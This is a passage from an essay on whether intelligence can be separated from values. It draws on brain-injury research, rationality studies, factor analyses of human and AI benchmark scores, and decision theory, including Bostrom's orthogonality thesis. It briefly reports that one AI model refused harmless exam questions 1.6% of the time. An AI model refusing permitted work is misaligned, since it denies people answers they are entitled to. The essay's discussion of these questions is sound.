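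Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, tested this explanation by shuffling the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start, while keeping the overall wins and losses the same. Patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. This result is hard to reconcile with a general blindness to future consequences, because players still had to tell good decks from bad ones. The patients' difficulty is not trivial, though. The same researchers had found earlier that patients who were worse at adapting to reversed rules were also more impaired in daily life, where jobs, friendships and investments that begin well can turn bad.

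### Where the hypothesis stands

The gambling task has been more successful than the theory behind it. Chiu and colleagues counted more than 800 articles on the task by 2017, but they listed as unresolved what kind of brain damage it detects and whether it measures conscious or unconscious learning. Many other groups also do poorly at it, including people with schizophrenia, gambling disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, so a bad score is weak evidence for any particular cause. In Damasio's favour, Latibeaudiere and colleagues also report that people with amygdala damage play badly and do not sweat even after they win or lose.

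*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 20 studies and found a small to moderate link between sweating in anticipation and playing well. Sweating could contribute to good choices, but it could also be a by-product of knowing which decks are risky. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (2023) reports two experiments in which people chose between two options whose payoffs changed over time, much as deck B starts well and then turns bad. Participants learned which option was better and adapted moderately well after the change, but their skin conductance provided little evidence that bodily states had helped them do either.

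The most doubtful part of the hypothesis is the claim that emotions guide decisions through changes in the body. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) argues that there is "rather overwhelming evidence against an important role for body responses" in producing emotions. It objects to the idea that the brain first values something, then changes the body, and then uses those changes to work out what to do. Even if this objection is right, emotional processes in the brain could still be important for decisions. The patients remain evidence for that weaker view, however the sweat results are interpreted.

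### Normal intelligence and bad decisions

Both sides of the argument about superintelligence can cite these patients as evidence. People who think intelligence and emotion are separable can point out that the patients' IQ scores stayed normal after they lost much of their ordinary emotion. Mitchell can point to the trouble the patients had managing a job and knowing whom to trust. If general intelligence includes those abilities, the injury reduced it in a way the IQ tests didn't detect.

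The second interpretation does not depend on Mitchell's broad idea of intelligence, because Bostrom's narrower definition, skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, also covers what the patients had trouble with. They presumably wanted to win the card game, and wanted their work and friendships to go well, but they had become worse at getting what they wanted, which is a failure of instrumental rationality. They had not started to want strange things, as the man who does not care about future Tuesdays does. They are also unlike paperclip maximisers, which plan excellently and whose goals are the problem.

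But the evidence does not show that a mind without emotions would plan badly. Damage to a brain region disrupts everything the region does, and one that connects emotion to decisions may also update habits, as the reversal experiments suggest. The patients also kept some emotions. But they had grown up with normal ones, and their surviving knowledge of social life came from years of caring what other people thought. A person who had never had any emotions might have learned much less. Patients like these cannot show what intelligence would be like if it had developed without emotion.

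### How far intelligence and rationality come apart

Intelligent people without brain injuries can also make foolish decisions. The psychologist Keith Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for the inability to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) treat both intelligence and habits of thought, such as looking for evidence against one's own opinions, as components of rationality. IQ tests measure how much mental power people can apply to a problem, but reveal little about how readily people apply it in ordinary life.

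A well-known puzzle illustrates the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is 5 cents, but most people immediately think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The arithmetic is easy for almost any adult, so most people who get it wrong have failed to check their answer.

*“Dysrationalia” Among University Students* (Erceg, Galić and Bubić, 2019) reports that tests of rational thinking generally have little or no correlation with intelligence. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In the study, 159 Croatian students took a difficult test of abstract reasoning and answered questions about luck, astrology and prophetic dreams. Their intelligence scores had almost no correlation with how superstitious they were (−0.04). However, the students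 were mostly above average in intelligence and not very superstitious, and correlations tend to be smaller when the people in a study are so alike. Skill at rational thinking was also only weakly correlated with superstition (−0.18).

Low correlations between rationality tests and intelligence are interesting only if the tests measure one thing well. The psychologist Lazar Stankov doubts that they do. *Overemphasized “g”* (Stankov, 2017) describes a study of seven cognitive biases, including overconfidence and the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already paid for it. On average, people's scores on one bias had a correlation of only 0.06 with their scores on another. By contrast, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. The two broad factors that the researchers extracted from the biases had an average correlation of 0.17 with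 intelligence. Stankov concludes that there may be no general trait of rationality to distinguish from intelligence. One clever person might be overconfident and another prone to the sunk-cost effect, without the two having much in common.

Poor measurement also makes correlations look smaller than they are, because a noisy test score cannot correlate highly with anything. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies of individual differences in such biases. Of the 78 that used several questions to measure a bias, only 14 reported how consistent the answers were. The reported consistency was usually acceptable, but it was repeatedly low for sunk costs and for framing, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses.

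Latent-variable studies try to get around this problem by giving people several tests of each ability and estimating what the tests have in common, which removes much of the noise in any single test. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2023) did this with 331 people and found a correlation of 0.54 between the two abilities, far higher than 0.17. Some of the rationality tests did not fit the common factor. More intelligent people therefore tend to be more rational, but intelligence leaves most of the variation in rationality unexplained.

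Even the most rational habits do not reliably go together. Scores on Stanovich and Toplak's questionnaire about open-minded thinking predict performance on many reasoning problems, even after researchers account for cognitive ability. Yet people with high scores are no better at avoiding "myside" thinking, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports their own side, even though avoiding it is almost what being open-minded means.

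How much of this applies to a superintelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure, a very intelligent machine could still reason carelessly, as many clever people do. But if it is skill at achieving goals across many situations, then someone who regularly fails to check an easy sum, or bets on a dream, is to that extent less intelligent. A machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually every domain could not have many such faults, because people would outperform it wherever they mattered. Dysrationalia is therefore better evidence about machines with uneven abilities than about superintelligent ones. It also isn't evidence about whether intelligent agents choose worthwhile goals, because tests like the bat-and-ball puzzle measure how well people reason, not what they want.

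### Intelligence without fellow feeling

Psychopathy is a more direct test of whether a person can be intelligent without caring about others. Psychologists use the term for a group of traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. If concern for others is an important part of human intelligence, Mitchell's view might lead us to expect psychopaths to be less intelligent than other people, whereas popular fiction portrays them as unusually brilliant.

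Neither idea fits the evidence well. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera et al., 2019) combined many earlier studies and found an overall correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. People with more psychopathic traits tend to do slightly worse on intelligence tests, but the difference is so small that a person's score is almost useless for predicting how psychopathic they are. Charm and manipulativeness were associated with slightly higher intelligence, while callousness and lack of guilt were associated with slightly lower intelligence.

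So a person can be callous and do well on an intelligence test, which counts against the idea that test intelligence requires much sympathy. It counts less against Mitchell's broader claim, because people with psychopathic traits still have emotions such as anger, boredom and greed, and many of them manage their lives badly. They also have values, though often selfish ones. The evidence supports a narrower separation, between the ability to reason and concern for other people, which matters more to anyone worried about a powerful machine.

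### The emotion or the job it does

If people need emotions to make good decisions, machines might need them too, or they might need only something that does the same job. Damasio's theory points towards the second answer. He distinguishes a "body loop", in which the heart and stomach change and the brain registers the change, from an "as if" loop, in which the brain produces the corresponding pattern directly, bypassing the body. He thinks the body loop evolved first, but people may now use the "as if" loop more often. If the brain can make most decisions without the body's contribution, a machine might not need a body at all.

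*Biomimetic Synthetic Somatic Markers in the Pixelverse* (2026) proposes artificial somatic markers for AI, based on Damasio's idea that quick evaluations can narrow a decision without examining every possible future. The card game requires much less. Latibeaudiere and colleagues describe the Expectancy Valence Learning model, a mathematical model of how people play, which keeps an expectation for each deck and adjusts it after every card. It has separate settings for how heavily a player weighs gains against losses, how quickly old results fade, and how consistently the player follows the expectations. An even simpler rule, which stays with a deck after a win and leaves it after a loss, fits people's choices better. Neither model captures everything people do, but a program that nobody would think felt fear could play the game well by trying each deck often enough and keeping an average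 of the results.

Some of the patients could say correctly which decks were bad and still chose them, which suggests that such a program's estimates of value are useless unless they affect what it does. In people, emotion may help to connect knowledge to action. A simple program makes this connection automatically, because it takes whichever option has the highest number. A machine that had to balance many aims in a changing world would need something more elaborate, perhaps including functional emotions. If every capable machine turned out to have them, that would partly support Mitchell's view.

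However, these emotions might have nothing to do with people, like a paperclip maximiser's fear of running out of wire. In Damasio's account, a marker records what has been rewarding or painful for a particular individual. Much of the reward and pain in a human life comes from other people, which may be why so many of our markers concern their approval, anger or distress. A machine's markers would depend on what its training rewarded.

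## Is intelligence one ability or many?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little obvious in common. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to have better memories and to be better at imagining shapes from another angle. Spearman thought that a single quantity, general intelligence, contributed to all these scores.

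People who write about superintelligence often picture intelligence as a quantity like temperature, which engineers could keep increasing. If they are right, a much more intelligent machine would be better at everything, including understanding people. But if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, a machine could surpass every living mathematician and still fail to understand an obvious joke.

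### Extracting a general factor

Suppose 1,000 people take ten tests. A researcher rescales the scores so that every test has the same average and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. In people, these correlations average about 0.45 to 0.50, according to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores that varies most from person to person, which is called the first principal component. Factor analysis, a closely related method, considers only the variation that the tests share. Psychologists call the result of either method the general factor, or *g*.

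If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k* of all the variation in scores. With ten tests and correlations of 0.45, this is about 50%, and studies of people typically report 40% to 50%. With four tests, the same correlations would give 59%. A high percentage from a few tests is therefore partly due to the small number of tests.

The general factor is one of the most reliable findings in psychology. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95. They also predict how well people do at school and at work. But a general factor appears whenever tests correlate positively, whatever the cause. Krakauer therefore distinguishes *g* as a statistical pattern, which hardly anyone disputes, from *g* as a single mental capacity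 that causes the pattern. Similarly, a price index summarises thousands of prices that tend to rise together, but it doesn't cause them to rise.

Psychologists have suggested several ways in which tests could correlate without a single cause. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that the mind might have a huge number of small, independent processes, with each test drawing on a sample of them. If every test used a random half of the processes, any two tests would share many of them, and their correlation would be about 0.5. In this explanation, known as the sampling theory, no process has to be involved in every test.

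In 2016, Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process-overlap theory, in which some mental processes play a larger role in test scores than others. Most tests require people to control their attention and keep several things in mind, so someone who is bad at this will score lower on most of them, however good their other abilities are.

According to mutualism, a theory from Han van der Maas and colleagues, mental abilities that start out unconnected become correlated as children develop, because each ability helps the others to grow. For example, a child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, learns more from books, and so has more knowledge to reason with. If this theory is correct, the human general factor is partly a product of childhood, and a machine that acquired its abilities in some other way might not have one.

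### Mental modules

Another tradition emphasises how separate our abilities are. A mental module is a specialised system that does one kind of job, largely independently of the rest of the mind. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the idea famous in 1983, using visual illusions as evidence. In one illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after we have measured them. Our knowledge apparently does not affect what we see. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular but that general reasoning was not. Some evolutionary psychologists went further, claiming that the whole mind consists of modules, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem such as recognising faces or catching cheats.

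Modules and a general factor can both exist. People with long arms tend to have long legs, because the same genes and childhood diet affect both, but a person can still lose one limb without losing the others. Similarly, a general factor describes differences between people, and is weak evidence about which parts of a single mind could work without the rest. Brain injuries are better evidence. Damasio's patients kept normal scores on IQ tests while their practical decisions became much worse, so test performance and practical decision-making must depend on partly different mechanisms.

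Few psychologists now think that all of our reasoning divides neatly into modules, and even Fodor did not. If the whole mind were modular, concern for other people might be a separate module that an engineer could leave out. That would be a difficulty for Mitchell, who thinks human intelligence is strongly integrated.

### The general factor in AI models

Researchers have begun to run the same analysis on AI, using models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions for AI models) in place of tests.

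Ilić and Gignac took their data from the website Hugging Face in March 2024. They reduced an initial 3,862 language models, many of them near copies of one another, to 591. The 12 tests covered school mathematics, law, medicine, history and common sense, among other subjects. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the figure for humans. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation.

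Later analyses also found a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that it accounted for 75% of the variation in scores in a sample of 156 models. The share was about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. That analysis used a more varied set of benchmarks, including tests of operating a computer and understanding video. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing, so the calculations use much smaller groups of models.

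| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation due to the general factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least eight scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About 50% |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 4 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 4 | 80% |
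| Krakauer, from September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The percentages are high partly because models don't get tired or have bad days, so their scores contain less noise. The tests may also be too similar. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests involved spatial reasoning, and a single factor did not fit their results well until they added a second one for knowledge and reading. But similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since even the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

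A bigger problem is that the samples mix very different generations of models. If a psychologist tested toddlers and adults together, the adults would do better on every test, so the scores would correlate strongly. Something similar happens when a sample includes both small, old models and large, new ones. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data seems to be largely a stand-in for model size. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that comparing models released years apart raises such figures. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the general factor fell from 90% to 77%. The factor is still large, so AI's improvement over time cannot explain all of it.

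Krakauer claims that the general factor has been getting weaker. Until early 2024, AI companies were all improving their models in much the same way, by making them bigger and using more data, and the models improved at everything together. Companies then began to specialise, for example by training models to reason at length before answering, and the factor fell from 92% to 64%. The 64% figure is based on only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. The fall from 92% to 77% on a set of five benchmarks is better supported, with seven models in each period. But the earlier period lasted a year and the later one six months, so the earlier models may have differed more in overall quality, which would strengthen their general factor. The average correlation behind the 64% figure was still 0.43, close to the average for people, so even that figure does not show that the models' intelligence is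 fragmented.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from five benchmarks and found that the remaining correlations were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. This may be true, but the calculation is poor evidence for it. Once the general factor is removed, what is left of each model's five scores has to roughly cancel out, so the remaining correlations will average about −0.25 whether or not there is any trade-off. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Models that were unusually good at competition mathematics were also good at graduate-level science, and skill at school arithmetic went with skill at writing code.

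### One ability, or many that developers pay for?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce a strong general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so increasing it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to work on each one separately, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

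The history of AI contains evidence for both answers. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess and AlphaGo at Go, but neither could do anything else. Language models seemed to be evidence for a single general ability, because learning to predict the next word of ordinary web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at operating computers from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the pattern matched Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on making these models good at long tasks such as programming, and they had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI warns that the component is only borderline statistically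 significant.

More recent models also have specialities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's capabilities index and set a record of 170 on the mathematical part. But it scored 164 for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields. GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came top overall but was again weak at software engineering. These differences are real but fairly small, and no leading model is excellent at mathematics but incapable of programming.

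Epoch AI suggests that a good way to tell the two worlds apart would be to give models an unusual test that nobody had trained them for, and see whether the scores matched their general ability. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this by adapting three tests that psychologists use on people: completing a pattern of shapes, searching boxes for hidden tokens without checking the same box twice, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with an average of 11 ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. However, scores on the pictorial version of the pattern test barely correlated with that average (0.09). With so few models, neither figure is precise, and developers may well have trained the models on similar puzzles.

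The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the answer affects what a superintelligence might lack. In a fully deep world, a machine that was superhuman at science would also be superhuman at understanding people, without anyone having to teach it. In a contingent world, it would understand people well only if its developers had paid to train it in that skill. They would have good commercial reasons to do so, since customers want assistants that understand them, but a company that wanted an AI only for science might not bother.

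### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to ranking minds from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in a range of environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and anyone who wants a single score has to decide how much each one counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any such decision is arbitrary.

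Suppose one system scores 90 for mathematics and 40 for vision, and another scores 60 for both. The first has the higher average, 65 to 60, if the two subjects count equally, but the second has the higher average, 60 to about 57, if vision counts twice as much. Human abilities are a peculiar standard for choosing the weights. We learn languages easily and find abstract logic hard, we cannot sense electric fields in water, and almost all our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea.

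Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that work like ours "familiar" and minds that don't "strange". A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI system's is stranger than either, because it shares no evolutionary history with us and is built very differently. They expect AI systems to keep combining superhuman abilities with errors that hardly any human would make, and they think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms us at virtually everything.

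If they are right, we should be careful about what we infer from a foolish mistake. Researchers can make an image-recognition program label a photograph as something completely different by altering it too slightly for anyone to notice. Critics take this as proof that the program never understood the image. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments in which such programs responded consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool us every time without showing that we lack general intelligence. The same could be true of the mistake made by the models that subtracted Oliver's five small kiwis in the arithmetic problem Mitchell cites.

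The argument against a single scale of intelligence is convincing, but Bostrom does not need one to say that a superintelligence is more intelligent than we are. A superintelligence in his sense would beat us at virtually everything, and a system that is better at every task gets the higher total however we weight the tasks.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that good performance on one type of task cannot justify assumptions about broader abilities. This claim seems too strong for today's language models. If their scores on different benchmarks correlate at around 0.7, a high score on one is decent evidence of a high score on another. But this applies only to the kinds of tasks people put in benchmarks, and only to models built in roughly the same way.

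### What the newest models are good and bad at

Kelly and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* were errors of visual perception. One recurring cause was overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring.

They also found that people and models have trouble with different things. People were most accurate on questions about pictures (84%) and least accurate on questions about mathematics and following procedures (76%), while models were most accurate on mathematics and procedures (98%) and least accurate on pictures (83%). Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types that people found easier tended to be harder for models. The team's choice of questions may have exaggerated this pattern. People made silly mistakes too. When four people had to list the capital letters in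 a sentence, three left out a letter or added one.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar contrast in the search for hidden tokens. People's main difficulty was remembering which boxes they had opened. The models had a complete record of their moves but used it badly when the boxes appeared in a picture. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had difficulty with the same versions of the tests as people did. This is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect, and it shows that models can have both a strong general factor and a pattern of strengths very unlike that of humans.

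The best models' inconsistency is a different sort of weakness. When a leading model failed on a group of four similar questions, it usually got three of them right on every attempt, so it did not lack the ability in question. Requiring all 16 answers to be right is also strict, since a system with a 1% chance of error on each attempt would succeed only about 85% of the time. Nobody gave people the same 16 attempts, so we don't know how much better they would do.

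Some of this strangeness may be temporary. Claude Fable 5.1's score for getting everything right was 46 percentage points lower on questions with pictures than on questions in words. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the gap was 8 points. If developers can close such gaps by working on them, the gaps are better evidence of what companies have prioritised than of any permanent limit on machines without bodies.

Epoch AI has also tried models on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average. The researchers chose real work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because companies sometimes train models for the benchmarks, much as schools coach pupils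 for an exam. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round with newer models. Again, none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, the two models in Hong's title, show how a single score can be misleading. They have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but on *Humanity's First Exam*, Astra came first and Fable came ninth out of 18. Astra got all 16 attempts right 92% of the time, compared with 74% for Fable.

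None of these systems is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because people still outperform them at too many ordinary tasks. But the results do not show that ability must be uneven. Even a model that remains much better at mathematics than at vision can become superhuman at both.

### Abilities and goals

"Intelligent along one dimension" can describe a machine that is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, or one that is good at everything but whose only goal is to make paperclips. By itself, the general factor is relevant only to the first meaning. Factor analysis finds patterns in the data it is given, and these researchers used test scores. Two models with identical scores on every benchmark would be rated equally intelligent even if one had the goal of curing diseases and the other had the goal of spreading them.

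So these studies don't give much support to either side of the argument about superintelligence. A strong general factor does not support Mitchell's view that values are tied to intelligence, because it only links abilities to one another. A completely modular mind would not prove Bostrom right either, since it might still need some values to decide which modules to use. To learn whether models' values change as their abilities grow, researchers have to measure the values too.

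We cannot simply infer a superintelligence's values from what usually accompanies intelligence in people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that such connections, like the one between intelligence and sentience, might be absent in strange intelligences.

Test scores still partly reflect a model's values, because a test measures what a model does, and a model may decline a task it could easily do. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time on *Humanity's First Exam*, although the questions were harmless, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Without the refusals, its reliability score would have been 67% instead of 63%.

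## Does decision theory let intelligence serve any goal?

We cannot learn from test scores whether a brilliant machine could want nothing but paperclips. People who think it could usually argue from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, in which a good decision depends on two separate things: what an agent believes and what it wants. If the two really are separate, an engineer could in principle change what a machine wants without making it less intelligent.

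### Expected utility

A utility function gives higher numbers to outcomes that an agent likes more. To find the expected utility of an action, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A bet with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 50% chance of one worth 2 has an expected utility of 6.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when an agent's choices between gambles fit this pattern. They set four conditions:

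- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one or likes them equally.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B, and B to C, also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B, and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

They proved that an agent meets all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function for which it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose Ana's favourite holiday is a week in Rome, her least favourite is a week at home, and camping is in between. We give Rome 1 and home 0. By continuity, some gamble between Rome and home is as good to her as camping. If that gamble gives a 60% chance of Rome, camping gets 0.6. Independence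 then lets us replace camping, wherever it appears in a gamble, with a 60% chance of Rome and a 40% chance of home. Every gamble then reduces to an overall chance of Rome, with home otherwise, and Ana prefers the gamble with the higher chance of Rome.

None of the conditions restricts what the agent wants. They rule out patterns such as preferring Rome to camping, camping to home, and home to Rome, which would let a travel agent charge Ana a small fee for each swap indefinitely. But an agent that only wants more paperclips can satisfy the conditions as easily as one that wants to prevent deaths. The man who ignores future Tuesdays could satisfy them all on a Monday, although his preferences would change when he woke up on Tuesday.

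The theorem describes an agent's choices, and does not imply that the agent calculates with utilities or stores them anywhere. It also does not imply that the agent is clever, since someone with perfectly consistent preferences might have no idea how to get what he wants. The goal need not be simple, because a utility function could give weight to a thousand different things. Heylighen may be right that no single utility function could replace our many conflicting values, but if so, our choices must break at least one of the four conditions, as people's choices often do.

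### One planner with three goals

Imagine a computer that manages a paperclip factory beside a river. It can run the machines at full speed, run them at normal speed or shut them down, and it has these beliefs about what would happen:

| Action | 1,000 clips, polluted river | 400 clips, clean river | No clips, clean river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Normal speed | 10% | 90% | 0% |
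| Shut down | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Now give the computer one of three utility functions. The paperclip function just counts clips, so the outcomes are worth 1,000, 400 and 0. The river function gives 0 to a polluted river and 100 to a clean one. The town function values both clips and clean water, and gives the outcomes −200, 100 and 0. These are the expected utilities:

| Action | Paperclip function | River function | Town function |
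|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | **900** | 10 | −180 |
| Normal speed | 460 | 90 | **70** |
| Shut down | 0 | **100** | 0 |

For example, with the town function, normal speed scores 0.1 × (−200) + 0.9 × 100 = 70. The computer would run at full speed for the paperclips, shut down for the river and run at normal speed for the town. Its beliefs and method of calculation are the same in all three cases, so it plans equally well for each.

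However, the example assumes the machine already has the relevant beliefs. A real machine would have to learn what full speed does to the river, and a machine that cared only about paperclips might never have tested the river water. If an engineer then gave it the river function, it would know very little about the river.

### Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence

To connect goals with intelligence, we need a precise definition of intelligence. The best-known one comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose *Universal Intelligence* (2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

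In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice and change the guess.

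Legg and Hutter then combine the agent's results from every environment into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.
- π is the agent, a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
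- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for more.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and the other with 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earned the full reward in the more complex environment and nothing in the simpler one would score about 0.03, while an all-rounder that earned half the reward in both would score about 0.08.

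Nobody can calculate these scores exactly because, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains, no program can work out the complexity of every environment. The weights also depend on the choice of reference computer, since an environment with a short description on one computer may have a long one on another. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls this choice "highly nontrivial". Hutter also described an ideal agent, AIXI, that maximises its expected reward across all these environments, though no real computer could run it. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same reference computer as AIXI.

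The reward comes from the environment, so the environment sets the goal. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent, but that would have limited each agent to one goal. They compare using rewards to training an animal, which may only want treats but will learn many tricks to get them.

This supports Bostrom less than it first appears to, because the formula measures how well an agent can adopt other goals. An agent with a high score can work towards almost anything that someone rewards, but an agent devoted to one goal, such as the paperclip maximiser, could score lower because of that devotion. In an environment that rewarded curing diseases, the maximiser would earn a low score if it ignored the reward and looked for wire, even if it planned brilliantly. It might cure diseases, though, if it expected the reward to lead to more paperclips.

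If we instead rated each agent by how well it achieves its own goal, an agent that only wanted to sit still would get nearly full marks everywhere, and we would have to call it highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal at all might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference.

Which of two agents is more intelligent can also depend on how much we value the distant future. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. They avoid choosing how much the future counts by leaving this to the environments too, since each one has a limited total reward to spread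 over time.

### Bostrom's argument

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom quickly concludes that an intelligent search for the best plan "can be performed in the service of any goal", because he is explicitly talking only about instrumental intelligence. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean that an agent's goals make sense as well as its plans. He wants to predict what machines would do, and a machine with senseless goals could still be very powerful.

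He also tries to make us rely less on our intuitions about minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were almost identical, so their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or its offspring, because it too would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

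Bostrom considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would form moral beliefs that motivated it to act well. He welcomes David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but does not rely on it. The agent's other desires might outweigh its moral beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. It might also be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

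This argument relies mostly on its definition of intelligence, and it shows only that a highly intelligent machine could have a ridiculous goal without contradiction. The definition of a fast marathon runner doesn't mention body weight, yet nobody who weighs 200 kilograms will ever run a fast marathon. Similarly, facts about how minds work might prevent a highly intelligent mind from having certain goals, and Mitchell thinks they do.

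### What would someone who denies the thesis have to accept?

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, tries to show that there are no such facts. He admits that the orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false. Besides the exceptions that Bostrom mentions, a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Setting such goals aside, he argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

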